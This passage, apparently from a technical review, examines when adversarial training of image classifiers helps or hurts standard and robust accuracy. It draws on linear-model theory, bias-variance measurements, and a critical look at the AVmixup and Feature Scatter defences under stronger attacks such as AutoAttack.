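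The hand-gesture experiment is closest to the theorem because it uses logistic regression on raw pixels. The task was to tell a pointing index finger from an L shape in near-infrared images of 200 × 200 pixels. Clarysse and colleagues trained the model on 300 images of ten people and tested it on 200 images of ten others. The robust error rose with the size of the black square used in training. Plots of the weights showed more weight on the background after adversarial training, as expected from the tilt towards noise. Images of the same person looked much alike, so the training set held less information than 300 independent images would.

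In a later study from the same group, *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) compared certified training with adversarial training. Certified training guards against a larger set of changes than the attacker can make so that it can guarantee a limit on the robust error. The study used 500 examples from two concentric spheres in only ten dimensions. As the attack lined up more closely with the direction that separates the classes, certified training fell behind adversarial training by up to 25 percentage points in standard error and 45 in robust error. Directed attacks can therefore make certified training perform worse than adversarial training even when data are plentiful, but this does not show that adversarial training itself fails under those conditions.

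### A staircase that needs more examples

Aditi Raghunathan, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues studied a milder failure in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, three years before Clarysse and colleagues. They built a regression problem in which the best predictor is both accurate and robust, but adversarial training on a small sample raises the standard error.

Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the rest lie slightly to either side of one. The correct output is the nearest whole number. The attacker can make the same small shifts, which never change the correct output. The true function is therefore a staircase, but its values at the whole numbers lie on the straight line f(x) = x. The learner fits a smooth curve, with a penalty on how sharply it bends.

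Standard training finds the straight line from a few examples and makes small errors only on the rare shifted inputs. Adversarial training must fit a curve that is level around every training point and steep in between. This more complex curve makes errors where there are no training points. Suppose the staircase has ten steps and the training set covers steps 0 to 4. At x = 8, the straight line correctly predicts 8, but a curve that has levelled off at 4 is unlikely to climb again.

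In Raghunathan and colleagues' design, the first five steps are common and the rest are rare. With ten steps, each rare step would have a probability just under 1%, so a sample of 40 would miss any particular rare step about 68% of the time. With 25,000 examples, the sample includes every step, and the adversarially trained curve is close to the true staircase. It also has a lower standard error than the curve from standard training, because it handles the shifted inputs as well.

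Raghunathan and colleagues chose the best penalty for each method at each sample size, and the training loss is convex, so neither poor tuning nor a failure to find the minimum explains the gap. They found a similar loss of accuracy when they added randomly chosen shifts to the training set instead of the worst ones. The harm comes from having to fit a more complex function. But adversarial training had the lower robust error at every sample size, so the staircase problem does not reproduce the result of Clarysse and colleagues.

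The outcome reverses when the staircase is flattened, so that the correct output is 0 everywhere, and the labels are noisy. The noise can tilt the curve that standard training fits. Adversarial training penalises any slope near a training point, because an attacker could exploit it, and this cancels some of the noise. Its standard error was lower than that of standard training at all sample sizes, though the gap shrank as the sample grew. Without label noise, both methods need only one example, so adversarial training has no advantage.

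MNIST behaved like the flat problem. Adversarial training lowered the standard error most in small samples, and the difference disappeared as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on the full training set. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this loss to training that had not converged, and with different starting weights they saw no loss at the same level of robustness. CIFAR-10 behaved more like the staircase, except that with about 100 training images adversarial training could be slightly more accurate than standard training.

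Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show how a correct extra example can increase error. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits its data. From the single example (0, 0, 1), whose output is 1, it learns (0, 0, 1). Adding the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error on the first weight halves, but the irrelevant second feature now has weight 0.5. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and the second has ten times the variance of the first, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.75, in units of the first feature's variance. If all the features had the same variance, the extra example could not raise the error. Clarysse and colleagues' classifier goes wrong for a related reason, since many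 weight vectors fit the data and training selects one that relies on irrelevant features.

Extra inputs without labels can help. In robust self-training, a standard model labels them, and adversarial training then uses them together with the original examples. With 1,000 such inputs, robust self-training brought the standard error on the staircase close to that of standard training. For linear regression without label noise, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the method improves robustness without raising the standard error. Clarysse and colleagues suspect that such remedies may not work against directed attacks, which weaken every feature that matters, but they leave the question to future experiments.

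## Whether adversarial training lowers variance, and against which attacks

The pruning argument and AFO concern different kinds of variance, and adversarial training can lower one while raising the other. The pruning argument concerns training-set variance, which is how much the learned classifier depends on which examples were in the training set. This variance should fall if adversarial training discards chance correlations. AFO concerns output variance, which is the spread of one fixed classifier's score within a class.

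### An example in which the two variances move apart

Suppose there is one strong feature, distributed as N(y, 1), and 100 weak features, distributed as N(0.3y, 1). The developer has 100 training examples and uses the earlier simplified classifier with a strong ℓ2 penalty. With an ℓ∞ training budget of 0.7, only the strong feature keeps any weight in nearly every sample. If we rescale each classifier so that its average margin is 1, the results are approximately:

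| Training | Output variance | Training-set variance | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.11 | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 0 | 84% |

Standard training produces a score that combines 101 features, so most of their noise cancels out. But it has to estimate 101 weights, so each new training set gives a slightly different classifier. After adversarial training, the score is just x₁ for every training set. This removes the training-set variance but leaves the score with all the noise of a single feature.

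We can't judge which classifier is better from either variance. Adversarial training removes the training-set variance here but lowers standard accuracy by 16 percentage points. Under an attack of 0.7, however, the adversarially trained classifier is right 62% of the time, while the standard classifier is almost always wrong, even though its score varies less.

Adversarial training can also raise variance across training samples. A learner that minimises output variance on its sample, as in Lee and colleagues' theory, favours whichever features look steady in that sample, and these may differ in the next one.

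### Bias and variance in neural networks

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, measured training-set variance in image classifiers. Let f_T(x) be the class probabilities that a network trained on the set T gives for the input x, and write the label y as a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Then

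variance = E_x Var_T[f_T(x)]

bias = E ‖y − E_T[f_T(x)]‖²

and the two add up to the expected squared error. The variance measures how much networks trained on different samples disagree, and the bias measures how far their average prediction is from the label.

To estimate bias and variance from one dataset, Yu and colleagues split the training images in half and train a network on each half, which for CIFAR-10 contains 25,000 images. When two networks train on independent samples of the same size, half the squared distance between their outputs equals the variance on average. Subtracting this from the squared error leaves the bias. The main measurements use unperturbed test images, so they help explain the standard error more than the robust error.

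Yu and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ training budget from 0 to 20/255 on CIFAR-10, and from 0 to 16/255 on CIFAR-100 and ten classes of ImageNet. On all three datasets, the bias rose steadily with the budget and made up most of the error. The variance rose, peaked near the "robust interpolation threshold", and then fell. This threshold is the smallest budget at which a network misclassifies more than 2% of its attacked training images. Early stopping moved both the peak and the threshold to smaller budgets. It also reduced the error at small budgets by lowering the variance, although the bias rose slightly.

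Whether adversarial training lowers variance therefore depends on the budget. As long as the network can fit nearly all its attacked training images, a larger budget makes the result more sensitive to the sample. Beyond that point, a larger budget works more like ordinary regularisation. Smaller training sets are easier to fit, so when data are scarce I expect variance to keep rising up to a larger budget. The linear model of directed attacks behaves this way, because the noise direction that gains weight depends on the sample.

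The large bias is evidence against chance correlations being the main reason for the lost standard accuracy, at least with 25,000 images. Suppose a fraction q of possible training sets produces networks that confidently misclassify an input, always as the same wrong class. That input adds an amount proportional to q² to the bias and q(1 − q) to the variance, so the variance is larger when q is below one half. Errors caused by chance correlations should rarely recur across training sets and should therefore appear mostly as variance, but Yu and colleagues found mostly errors shared by networks trained on different images.

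A familiar picture of why adversarially trained networks generalise poorly is not a reliable guide to what happens in high dimensions. It shows a box around each training point in a plane, with a jagged decision boundary that has to wind between the boxes. When Yu and colleagues trained a small network on 20 such points, the variance only rose as the budget grew. In 20 dimensions, with 200 examples, it rose and then fell, as it did for images.

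Adding random noise to the images once, before training, also failed to reproduce the pattern, because the variance only rose with the amount of noise. Drawing fresh noise for each batch did reproduce it. So the perturbations have to change during training but don't have to be worst-case.

The pattern also appears without a neural network. Yu and colleagues found the same peak in logistic regression with ℓ2 attacks, including on the two-part model of Tsipras and colleagues with 150 examples and 100 dimensions. The only difference was that the bias fell slightly before it rose. This gives some support for using linear models to study variance, but they don't fully reproduce the growth of bias in image networks.

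### The number of examples per feature

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, worked out exactly how the result depends on n/p, the number of training examples per feature. They let n and p grow with n/p fixed. The features are independent and standard normal, and the label is a weighted sum of them plus normal noise. The attacker's perturbations are limited in ℓ2 norm, and "error" means squared error divided by p.

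Let s² be the standard error, let w be the learned weights, and let v = ‖w‖₂/√p. The attack adds ε‖w‖₂ to the size of every prediction error. Since the average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, we have

robust error = s² + 2√(2/π)·ε·v·s + ε²v²

A model can therefore become more robust by predicting better or by having smaller weights. These goals conflict when data are plentiful, because shrinking correct weights makes predictions worse. In a small sample, the weights contain estimation errors, so shrinking them can also improve predictions.

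The table below gives solutions of the high-dimensional equations for training and test budgets of 0.5. As in one of Javanmard and colleagues' plots, the noise variance per feature and the average squared true weight are both 1. For n/p = 0.5, "standard training" means the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly.

| n/p | Standard error, standard training | Standard error, adversarial training | Robust error, standard training | Robust error, adversarial training |
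|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 4.42 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.05 | 1.76 |

Adversarial training lowers the robust error in every row but the standard error only in the first two. This agrees with Javanmard and colleagues' general finding that it lowers standard error when parameters outnumber examples and raises it when examples are plentiful. They attribute this to a trade-off between variance and bias. Near n/p = 1, the weights from standard training vary enormously from sample to sample, so any regularisation helps a great deal. At larger ratios there is less variance to remove, so the added bias matters more.

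The gain is small at n/p = 0.5 because the adversarially trained model still fits about 87% of the training labels exactly. This is close to the complete fit that Ribeiro and colleagues proved occurs with small budgets. Raising the training budget to 1, with the test budget still at 0.5, lowers the standard error to 1.90 and the robust error to 2.91. When data are this scarce, the best training budget can be larger than the budget of the attack the developer expects.

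A small enough budget lowers the standard error even with many examples per feature. With the same noise and signal, and r = n/p above 1, Javanmard and colleagues' formula for small budgets becomes

standard error ≈ r/(r − 1) − 2√(2/π)·ε·r/(r − 1)²

The initial rate of improvement is 3.2 per unit of budget at r = 2 but 0.2 at r = 10. At r = 10, the standard error starts to rise again at a budget of about 0.15. We therefore can't predict the effect of adversarial training from the ratio of examples to features unless we also know the budget.

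Javanmard and colleagues also found that the standard error peaks near n = p when the budget is small, and that the peak moves to fewer examples per feature as the budget grows. This resembles the variance peak in Yu and colleagues' networks, which also occurred where the model began failing to fit the attacked training set.

### The direction of the attack

Javanmard and colleagues' model does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, because all features are equally noisy and the attacker can use them all equally. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) studied linear classification with features of different strengths, attacks that favour some directions over others, and defences that protect some features more than others.

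They first prove that adversarial training has little effect if there is only one type of feature and data are plentiful. Compared with standard training, it changes both the standard and the robust error by at most a constant times d/n, where d is the number of features. Shrinking all of a classifier's weights equally does not change its predictions, unlike in regression. With plentiful data, adversarial training can therefore make a classifier more robust only by changing the relative weights, which requires features that differ in some relevant way.

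Tanner and colleagues then split the robust error into the standard error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but an attacker can make it mislabel. When the attack mostly used directions unrelated to the label, a large enough training budget reduced the boundary error to zero without reducing accuracy. When the attack was aligned with the true weights, reducing the boundary error raised the standard error, so the developer would have to use validation to find the training budget that gave the lowest robust error.

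The direction of the attack matters just as much when data are scarce. In Clarysse and colleagues' model with 50 examples, 999 noise features of variance 1 and a signal of ±3, the attacker has a budget of 2 in both training and testing. If the attacker can change only the signal, adversarial training raises the robust error from 25% to 41%. If the attacker can change only the noise features, with the same budget in the ℓ2 norm, adversarial training lowers the robust error from about 50% to 5% and the standard error from 2.2% to almost zero. Attacking the noise features makes them less useful for separating the training set, so the classifier relies more on the signal.

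Many non-robust features are neither pure noise nor strong signals. Protecting them costs accuracy but may still be worthwhile. For example, let x₁ have standard deviation 1 and x₂ have standard deviation 0.2, and let the label be the sign of x₁ + 5x₂. The two features contribute equally to the label, but an ℓ2 attacker can disturb x₂ far more easily relative to its natural variation. The following table shows the robust error of three classifiers:

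| Test budget ε | Weights (1, 5) | Weights (1, 1.5) | Weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| 0.05 | 14.3% | 19.4% | 27.0% |
| 0.1 | 28.2% | 23.4% | 29.1% |
| 0.2 | 52.9% | 32.5% | 33.6% |
| 0.4 | 85.1% | 52.4% | 43.0% |

Of these three, the true weights are best under the weakest attacks, a reduced weight on x₂ is best under moderate ones, and removing x₂ is best under the strongest. Tanner and colleagues' Proposition 4.2 gives a condition for when a small shift in protection lowers the robust error. As printed, the condition's signs conflict, because it implies that a shift that raises the standard error lowers the robust error under arbitrarily weak attacks. Their simulations agree with the example: protecting non-robust features more raised the standard error and lowered the boundary error, and the sum could rise or fall. They found that protecting all features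 equally worked well, since robust features have larger margins and lose less from the same protection.

A later study from some of the same researchers separates vulnerability due to wrong weights from vulnerability that even the correct weights would have. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's prediction but leaves the true score unchanged. In a linear model, such an attack must be perpendicular to the true weights. Under an ℓ2 budget, one exists if and only if

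ε‖w_⊥‖₂ ≥ |wᵀx|

where w_⊥ is the part of the learned weights perpendicular to the true ones. For independent standard normal features and ε = 1, this makes 34% of inputs vulnerable when the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights is 0.9, and 11% when it is 0.99. An unrestricted attack of the same size can change 68% of predictions in both cases. More data can bring the learned weights closer to the true ones and so remove the consistent attacks, but many inputs would still be close enough to the true boundary for an unrestricted attack to succeed.

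Clarysse and colleagues' directed attacks are not consistent in this sense, because they weaken the true signal even though they never reverse it.

### The norm of the attack and spurious features

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that the norm used in adversarial training can determine whether the training removes an unreliable feature or increases its weight. The paper distinguishes core features, which determine the label, from spurious features, such as a lake behind a waterbird, which predict the label only because they are correlated with core features. Its theory concerns linear regression with unlimited data.

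To see the effect, suppose the label equals a core feature x₁, and a spurious feature x₂ always equals k·x₁ in the training data. Any weights with w₁ + k·w₂ = 1 then predict perfectly. Among these, adversarial training prefers the weights with the smallest dual norm, which leave the attacker the least to exploit:

| Attack norm | Weights for k = 0.5 | Weights for k = 1 | Weights for k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
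| ℓ1 | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| ℓ2 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.3) |
| ℓ∞ | (1, 0) | Any split with no negative weight | (0, 0.33) |

Spreading the weight across features reduces the damage from an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker, who has to divide one budget among them, but not from an ℓ∞ attacker. Under ℓ∞, the model favors the spurious feature only if that feature's scale is large, because the same ε is then a smaller change relative to its scale. If x₂ also contained a little noise of its own, the model would favor the core feature at k = 1, where the two are otherwise tied.

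Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features that were only partly correlated. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the share of squared weight on spurious features grew with the attack budget. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it grew only when they scaled up the spurious features.

A chance correlation in a small sample resembles a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but not in new data. The norm therefore matters for pruning too. In the earlier example with 900 noise features and 100 training examples, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 raised standard accuracy from 91% to 97%. The same budget in ℓ2 left accuracy at 91%, and in ℓ1 it lowered accuracy to about 89% because it reduced only the largest weight, which belongs to the strong feature. A budget of 0.3 allows attacks of very different strength in each norm, but the results show that the benefit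 of pruning depends on the norm.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two network sizes, each trained against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks at five budgets. On one benchmark, they measured how much accuracy dropped when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from the same class. The drop was larger than for standard training in nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. For the larger network with the strongest ℓ2 training, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% after standard training. On Waterbirds, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than their standard counterparts when the background no longer matched the bird.

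These results fit the predicted difference between norms, but they don't test the effect of scarce data, because the networks learned from the full ImageNet training set, where correlations between objects and backgrounds are real. Strong adversarial training also lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy, from 75.8% to 56.1% in the larger network with the strongest ℓ2 attack, which makes the accuracy drops harder to compare.

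Relying on a spurious feature can improve robustness as long as the correlation holds. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that the colour predicted which half of the classes an image belonged to. Networks with standard training were more accurate under attack when this correlation was stronger, provided the test images were tinted the same way. So adversarial training may favour a spurious feature because the feature helps against the attack, even if relying on it makes the classifier less reliable when backgrounds or colours change.

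### Which view fits which conditions

The three views about scarce data mostly describe different conditions. In the linear models, the sample size, the budget and the direction of the attack together determine which one applies:

| Training examples | Attack | Effect of adversarial training | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few per feature | ℓ∞, with a budget above the weak features' strength but below the strong feature's | Usually lowers the robust error, and lowers the standard error unless the weak features jointly carry much signal | Pruning chance correlations |
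| Few per feature, with some weak features that look strong | ℓ∞, with a budget somewhat below the other weak features' strength | Can raise the robust error by taking weight from modestly robust features | AFO, in a modified form |
| Fewer than the noise features | Only along the signal | Raises the standard and robust errors | Harm even under the expected attack |
| Fewer than the noise features | Only along directions unrelated to the label | Lowers both errors | Pruning chance correlations |
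| About one or two per feature, in regression | ℓ2, with a moderate budget | Lowers both errors by shrinking noisy weights | Regularisation, without removing individual features |
| Many per feature | Strong enough to disturb useful weak features | Lowers the robust error but raises the standard error | The trade-off found with plentiful data |

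## Whether the linear account explains neural networks

In a linear model, researchers can see how much weight the classifier gives each feature. A neural network builds its own features from the pixels, so they have to infer from its behaviour what it relies on. Lee and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that AFO occurs in networks. A remedy based on their theory raised accuracy under attack, and a plot showed robust accuracy falling late in adversarial training, but both results also fit other explanations.

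### How AVmixup works

The remedy is AVmixup, short for Adversarial Vertex mixup. It adapts mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportion. For each training image x with label y, AVmixup takes these steps:

1. Find an adversarial perturbation δ with projected gradient descent, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Multiply it by a factor γ and add it to the image. This gives the adversarial vertex, x + γδ.
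3. Draw a number α at random between 0 and 1, and train on the blend αx + (1 − α)(x + γδ).
4. Blend the labels of the two ends in the same proportion.

The label at each end gives a share λ to the true class and splits the rest evenly among the other classes. For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues set γ = 2, with λ = 1 for the original image and λ = 0.1 for the vertex. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the vertex label gives each class 0.1, whatever the image shows.

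Suppose the attack raises a pixel from 100 to 108, the full budget of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. At the vertex, that pixel is 116. At α = 0.5 the network trains on the value 108, with a label of 0.55 for the true class and 0.05 for each of the others. The network therefore learns to become less confident as an image moves in the adversarial direction. Some of its training images lie outside the budget, because the pixel can go above 108.

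### What soft labels do to a weak feature

Lee and colleagues do not prove that soft labels keep weight on well-sampled weak features. Ordinary label smoothing softens every label by the same amount, and in the linear model it does not keep weight on these features once ε is at least η.

Let ℓ(m) be the loss at margin m. With softened labels, the loss rises again when the margin gets too large, but it remains convex. An ℓ∞ attacker can move the margin by up to ε‖w‖₁ in either direction, so the worst-case loss is the largest value of ℓ in that range. Giving a weak feature the weight wᵢ shifts the centre of the range by ηwᵢ on average and extends it by ε|wᵢ| on each side. If ε is at least η, the new range contains the old one, so the worst-case loss cannot fall. Jensen's inequality extends this result to noisy features, as in the proof of the zero-weight lemma. The best weight is still zero,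 so smoothing can preserve the feature only if training stops before it reaches the minimum.

AVmixup behaves differently because many of its training images carry less than the full perturbation. Take the simplified classifier with a strong ℓ2 penalty, two classes and an uninformative label at the vertex. At a fraction s of the way to the vertex, the label has strength 1 − s and the feature's mean is η − sγε. Averaged over s, the training signal for the feature is

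E[(1 − s)(η − sγε)] = η/2 − γε/6

This is positive when η exceeds γε/3. With γ = 2, a feature keeps some weight if its mean exceeds two thirds of the budget, whereas in ordinary adversarial training its mean must exceed the whole budget. In this model, AVmixup is adversarial training with a smaller budget.

AVmixup can raise or lower robust accuracy, depending on the strength of the attack. In the earlier example with ten imitators among 100 weak features, it raises robust accuracy from 80.7% to 83.3% at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.35 it lowers it from 51.9% to 47.1%, because an attack of this strength reverses the weak features that AVmixup preserves.

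### The reported gains depend on the attack

Lee and colleagues trained large image networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and attacked them in several ways. The attack called PGD20 takes 20 gradient steps to raise the cross-entropy loss, the loss normally used in training. CW20 takes 20 steps on a loss that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed, which compares the true class's score with the highest score of any other class. The results, in percent, were:

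| Training method | CIFAR-10, standard accuracy | CIFAR-10, PGD20 | CIFAR-10, CW20 | CIFAR-100, standard accuracy | CIFAR-100, PGD20 | CIFAR-100, CW20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5 | 0 | 0 | 78.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 86.9 | 46.3 | 47.4 | 61.3 | 25.2 | 23.0 |
| Adversarial, with 0.8 of each label on the true class | 87.3 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 62.1 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| AVmixup | 93.2 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 74.8 | 38.5 | 23.5 |

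Under PGD20, AVmixup gained 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Under CW20 it gained 6 points on CIFAR-10 and only half a point on CIFAR-100, where plain label smoothing did better.

PGD20 and CW20 search the same set of perturbations, so if an image is classified correctly under PGD20 but not under CW20, PGD20 missed an adversarial example within the budget. This happened for at least 15% of the CIFAR-100 test images after AVmixup. True robust accuracy cannot exceed the lowest figure in the row, so the large gain on CIFAR-100 mostly reflects a weakness of PGD20 against this kind of network.

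Lee and colleagues noticed the gap and suggest that training on blends makes a network closely fit the kinds of change it has seen. They warn that AVmixup may not withstand other attacks. To test this idea, they trained a network with mixup on images containing random noise. It correctly classified 94.9% of noisy test images but only 92.6% of clean ones.

They also tested for misleading gradients by attacking AVmixup networks with adversarial examples made for other networks. These transferred examples did less damage than direct attacks, which they took as a sign that the robustness was real. But the CIFAR-100 network also passed this check, even though CW20 reduced its accuracy to 23.5%. Its accuracy was 44.8% on PGD20 examples made for the adversarially trained network and 38.5% under direct PGD20.

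The higher standard accuracy is more credible, but a smaller effective budget could explain it. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports results for ordinary adversarial training of a similar network on CIFAR-10 with several budgets. Standard accuracy was 87.2% at 8/255, 91.8% at 4/255 and 94.2% at 2/255. AVmixup's 93.2% lies between the last two.

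### Later tests with stronger attacks

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The paper's main comparison includes Feature Scatter, a defence that Lee and colleagues combined with AVmixup, but not AVmixup itself.

Feature Scatter perturbs a batch of training images together, taking account of how they relate to one another. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, reported 70.5% accuracy under PGD20 on CIFAR-10, against 44.9% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, Feature Scatter's accuracy was only 36.6%, about 7 points below the 44.0% of the network of Mądry and colleagues.

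Feature Scatter's failure followed the same pattern as AVmixup's results on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was 64.4% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss but 37.3% under a targeted attack on the differences between class scores. The network of Mądry and colleagues had accuracies of 44.8% and 44.3% under the same two attacks.

Lee and colleagues reported accuracy of 82.3% under PGD20 and 71.9% under CW20 for Feature Scatter combined with AVmixup. Several results give reason to doubt these figures. Changing only the label settings shifted PGD20 accuracy within a range of 53% to 82%, while standard accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. On CIFAR-100, the combined method was slightly more accurate on images attacked with a single gradient step than on unaltered ones. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's main comparison at that budget had 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and all six networks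 in the comparison with standard accuracy above 90% scored below 37%.

The AVmixup results also vary within the paper. The main CIFAR-10 experiment gives 62.7% accuracy under ten gradient steps, but a test of different settings gives 53.2% for the same γ and label values. *Masking and Mixing Adversarial Training* (2023) reports being unable to match the earlier CIFAR-100 results after adapting the official CIFAR-10 code. However, blending images does not always produce false robustness. A related method in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (2021) reached a solid 48.6% accuracy under the full AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, though this is far below 82%.

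Even if AVmixup's gains were entirely real, they would be weak evidence for AFO. Lee and colleagues always used the full training sets and never measured which features a network relied on. The closest test of scarcity is to compare their results on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and CIFAR-100, which has 500. If AVmixup works by correcting a problem of scarce data, it should help more on CIFAR-100. It helped slightly more there under PGD20, but far less under CW20.

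### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Lee and colleagues plotted CIFAR-10 accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy on held-out images began to fall after about 40,000 of 80,000 training steps, while with AVmixup it kept rising. They present the fall as a second piece of evidence for AFO.

They also cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value at step 40,000. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described this pattern in 2020 and named it robust overfitting. It is common in adversarially trained networks, and they found that stopping early prevents most of the loss. The term describes a curve without naming its cause, which could still be AFO. But it could also be any other process that makes a network fit its attacked training images too closely, and we can't tell which from the curve.

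In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at 47.8% in epoch 108, then fell to 42.5% by the end. Choosing the best checkpoint therefore recovers about 5 points, close to AVmixup's 6-point gain under CW20.

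In Croce and Hein's tests, the network that Rice and colleagues trained kept 53.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. AVmixup kept 53.6% under CW20 alone, which is an easier test. The networks differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but a developer may be able to reach this level of robustness without soft labels or blended images.

Early stopping does not explain AVmixup's standard accuracy, since Rice and colleagues' network reached only 85.3%. It also does not explain why robust accuracy on new images is so low even at its peak, although it removes the late decline. The earlier finding that most of the standard error is bias, shared by networks trained on different images, suggests that chance correlations do not fully explain this.

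### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues propose a different cause of robust overfitting. Some features appear in only one class, while others, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, appear in several. Training with all-or-nothing labels penalises a network for using wheels to recognise a car, because wheels also raise the score for "truck". They suggest that the network first learns both kinds of feature, then later drops the shared ones to reduce its training loss further.

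To measure this, they look at the last layer of the network, where each class score is a sum of feature values multiplied by weights. For each class, they list these products, averaged over attacked test images of that class. They compute the cosine similarity between the lists for every pair of classes and add up the positive values. A higher total means the network uses more of the same features for different classes. With ten classes, the highest possible total is 90.

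| Training budget | Similarity at epoch 10 | Similarity at the best checkpoint | Similarity at the end | Robust accuracy, best → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% → 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% → 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% → 28.1% |

Similarity rose and fell with robust accuracy, and larger falls in one came with larger falls in the other. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern with ℓ2 attacks, on CIFAR-100, and in a vision transformer, a different type of network. Similarity barely changed at a budget of 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, or when they reduced robust overfitting with knowledge distillation, which trains the network towards another network's soft predictions.

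Their theory uses three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ when present and is zero otherwise. Let w₁ be the weight on a class's own feature and w₂ the weight on shared features. Training raises the margin over the closest rival class, whose average after an ℓ∞ attack is

w₁(μ − 2ε) + w₂(μ − σ/√π − 2ε)

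The factor 2 appears because the attacker can weaken the true class's features and strengthen the rival's at the same time. The term σ/√π appears because each rival lacks one of the true class's two shared features, and the smaller of the two values determines which rival is closest. Training therefore drops the shared features once ε exceeds μ/2 − σ/(2√π), but keeps each class's own feature until ε exceeds μ/2. Wei and colleagues prove that label smoothing raises the threshold for shared features.

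They also prove that putting weight on shared features helps robust classification, but the formula in that theorem compares the true class with one rival at a time. The conclusion can reverse when both rivals are present. Let μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, which is above the threshold of 0.36. Under attack, a classifier that ignores the shared features ranks the true class above any one rival 65.5% of the time, and equal weights raise this to 71.4%. But equal weights rank the true class above both rivals only 57% of the time, while ignoring the shared features still gives 65.5%. In this example, training therefore improves robust accuracy by dropping the shared features.

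The measurements are better evidence than the theorem, although they show only that shared features and robust accuracy decline together. In the model of Wei and colleagues, adversarial training discards features and soft labels preserve them, even though the model contains no non-robust features and assumes unlimited data. For AFO, this means that the success of soft labels cannot show that poorly sampled features were the original problem.

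### What networks do with planted features

Two other studies come closer to the linear theory because the researchers built the features into the data. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li divide each image into patches, a few of which contain a strong robust feature and many a weak non-robust one. The learner is a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every patch.

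Early in training, how fast a filter learns a feature depends on the cube of the feature's strength, summed over the patches, because the network's response to small inputs is cubic. In the simulation, one patch held a robust feature of strength 2 and 15 patches held a non-robust feature of strength 1. The sum was 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so standard training learned the non-robust feature first. The network then classified nearly every training example correctly, which left little gradient for learning the robust feature.

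Adversarial training with a budget of 1.2 started the same way. For about 150 epochs, the network had near-perfect standard accuracy and no robust accuracy. As the network came to depend on the non-robust feature, the attack grew strong enough to cancel that feature, which then stopped growing. An attack of 1.2 still leaves 0.8 of a robust feature of strength 2, so the robust feature kept growing and eventually dominated.

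This supports part of the linear account in a network that cannot be reduced to a simple penalty. In the linear lemma, the weight on a non-robust feature goes to zero, but here it only stops growing and the robust feature overtakes it. A network could therefore still depend somewhat on non-robust features long after adversarial training has made it robust.

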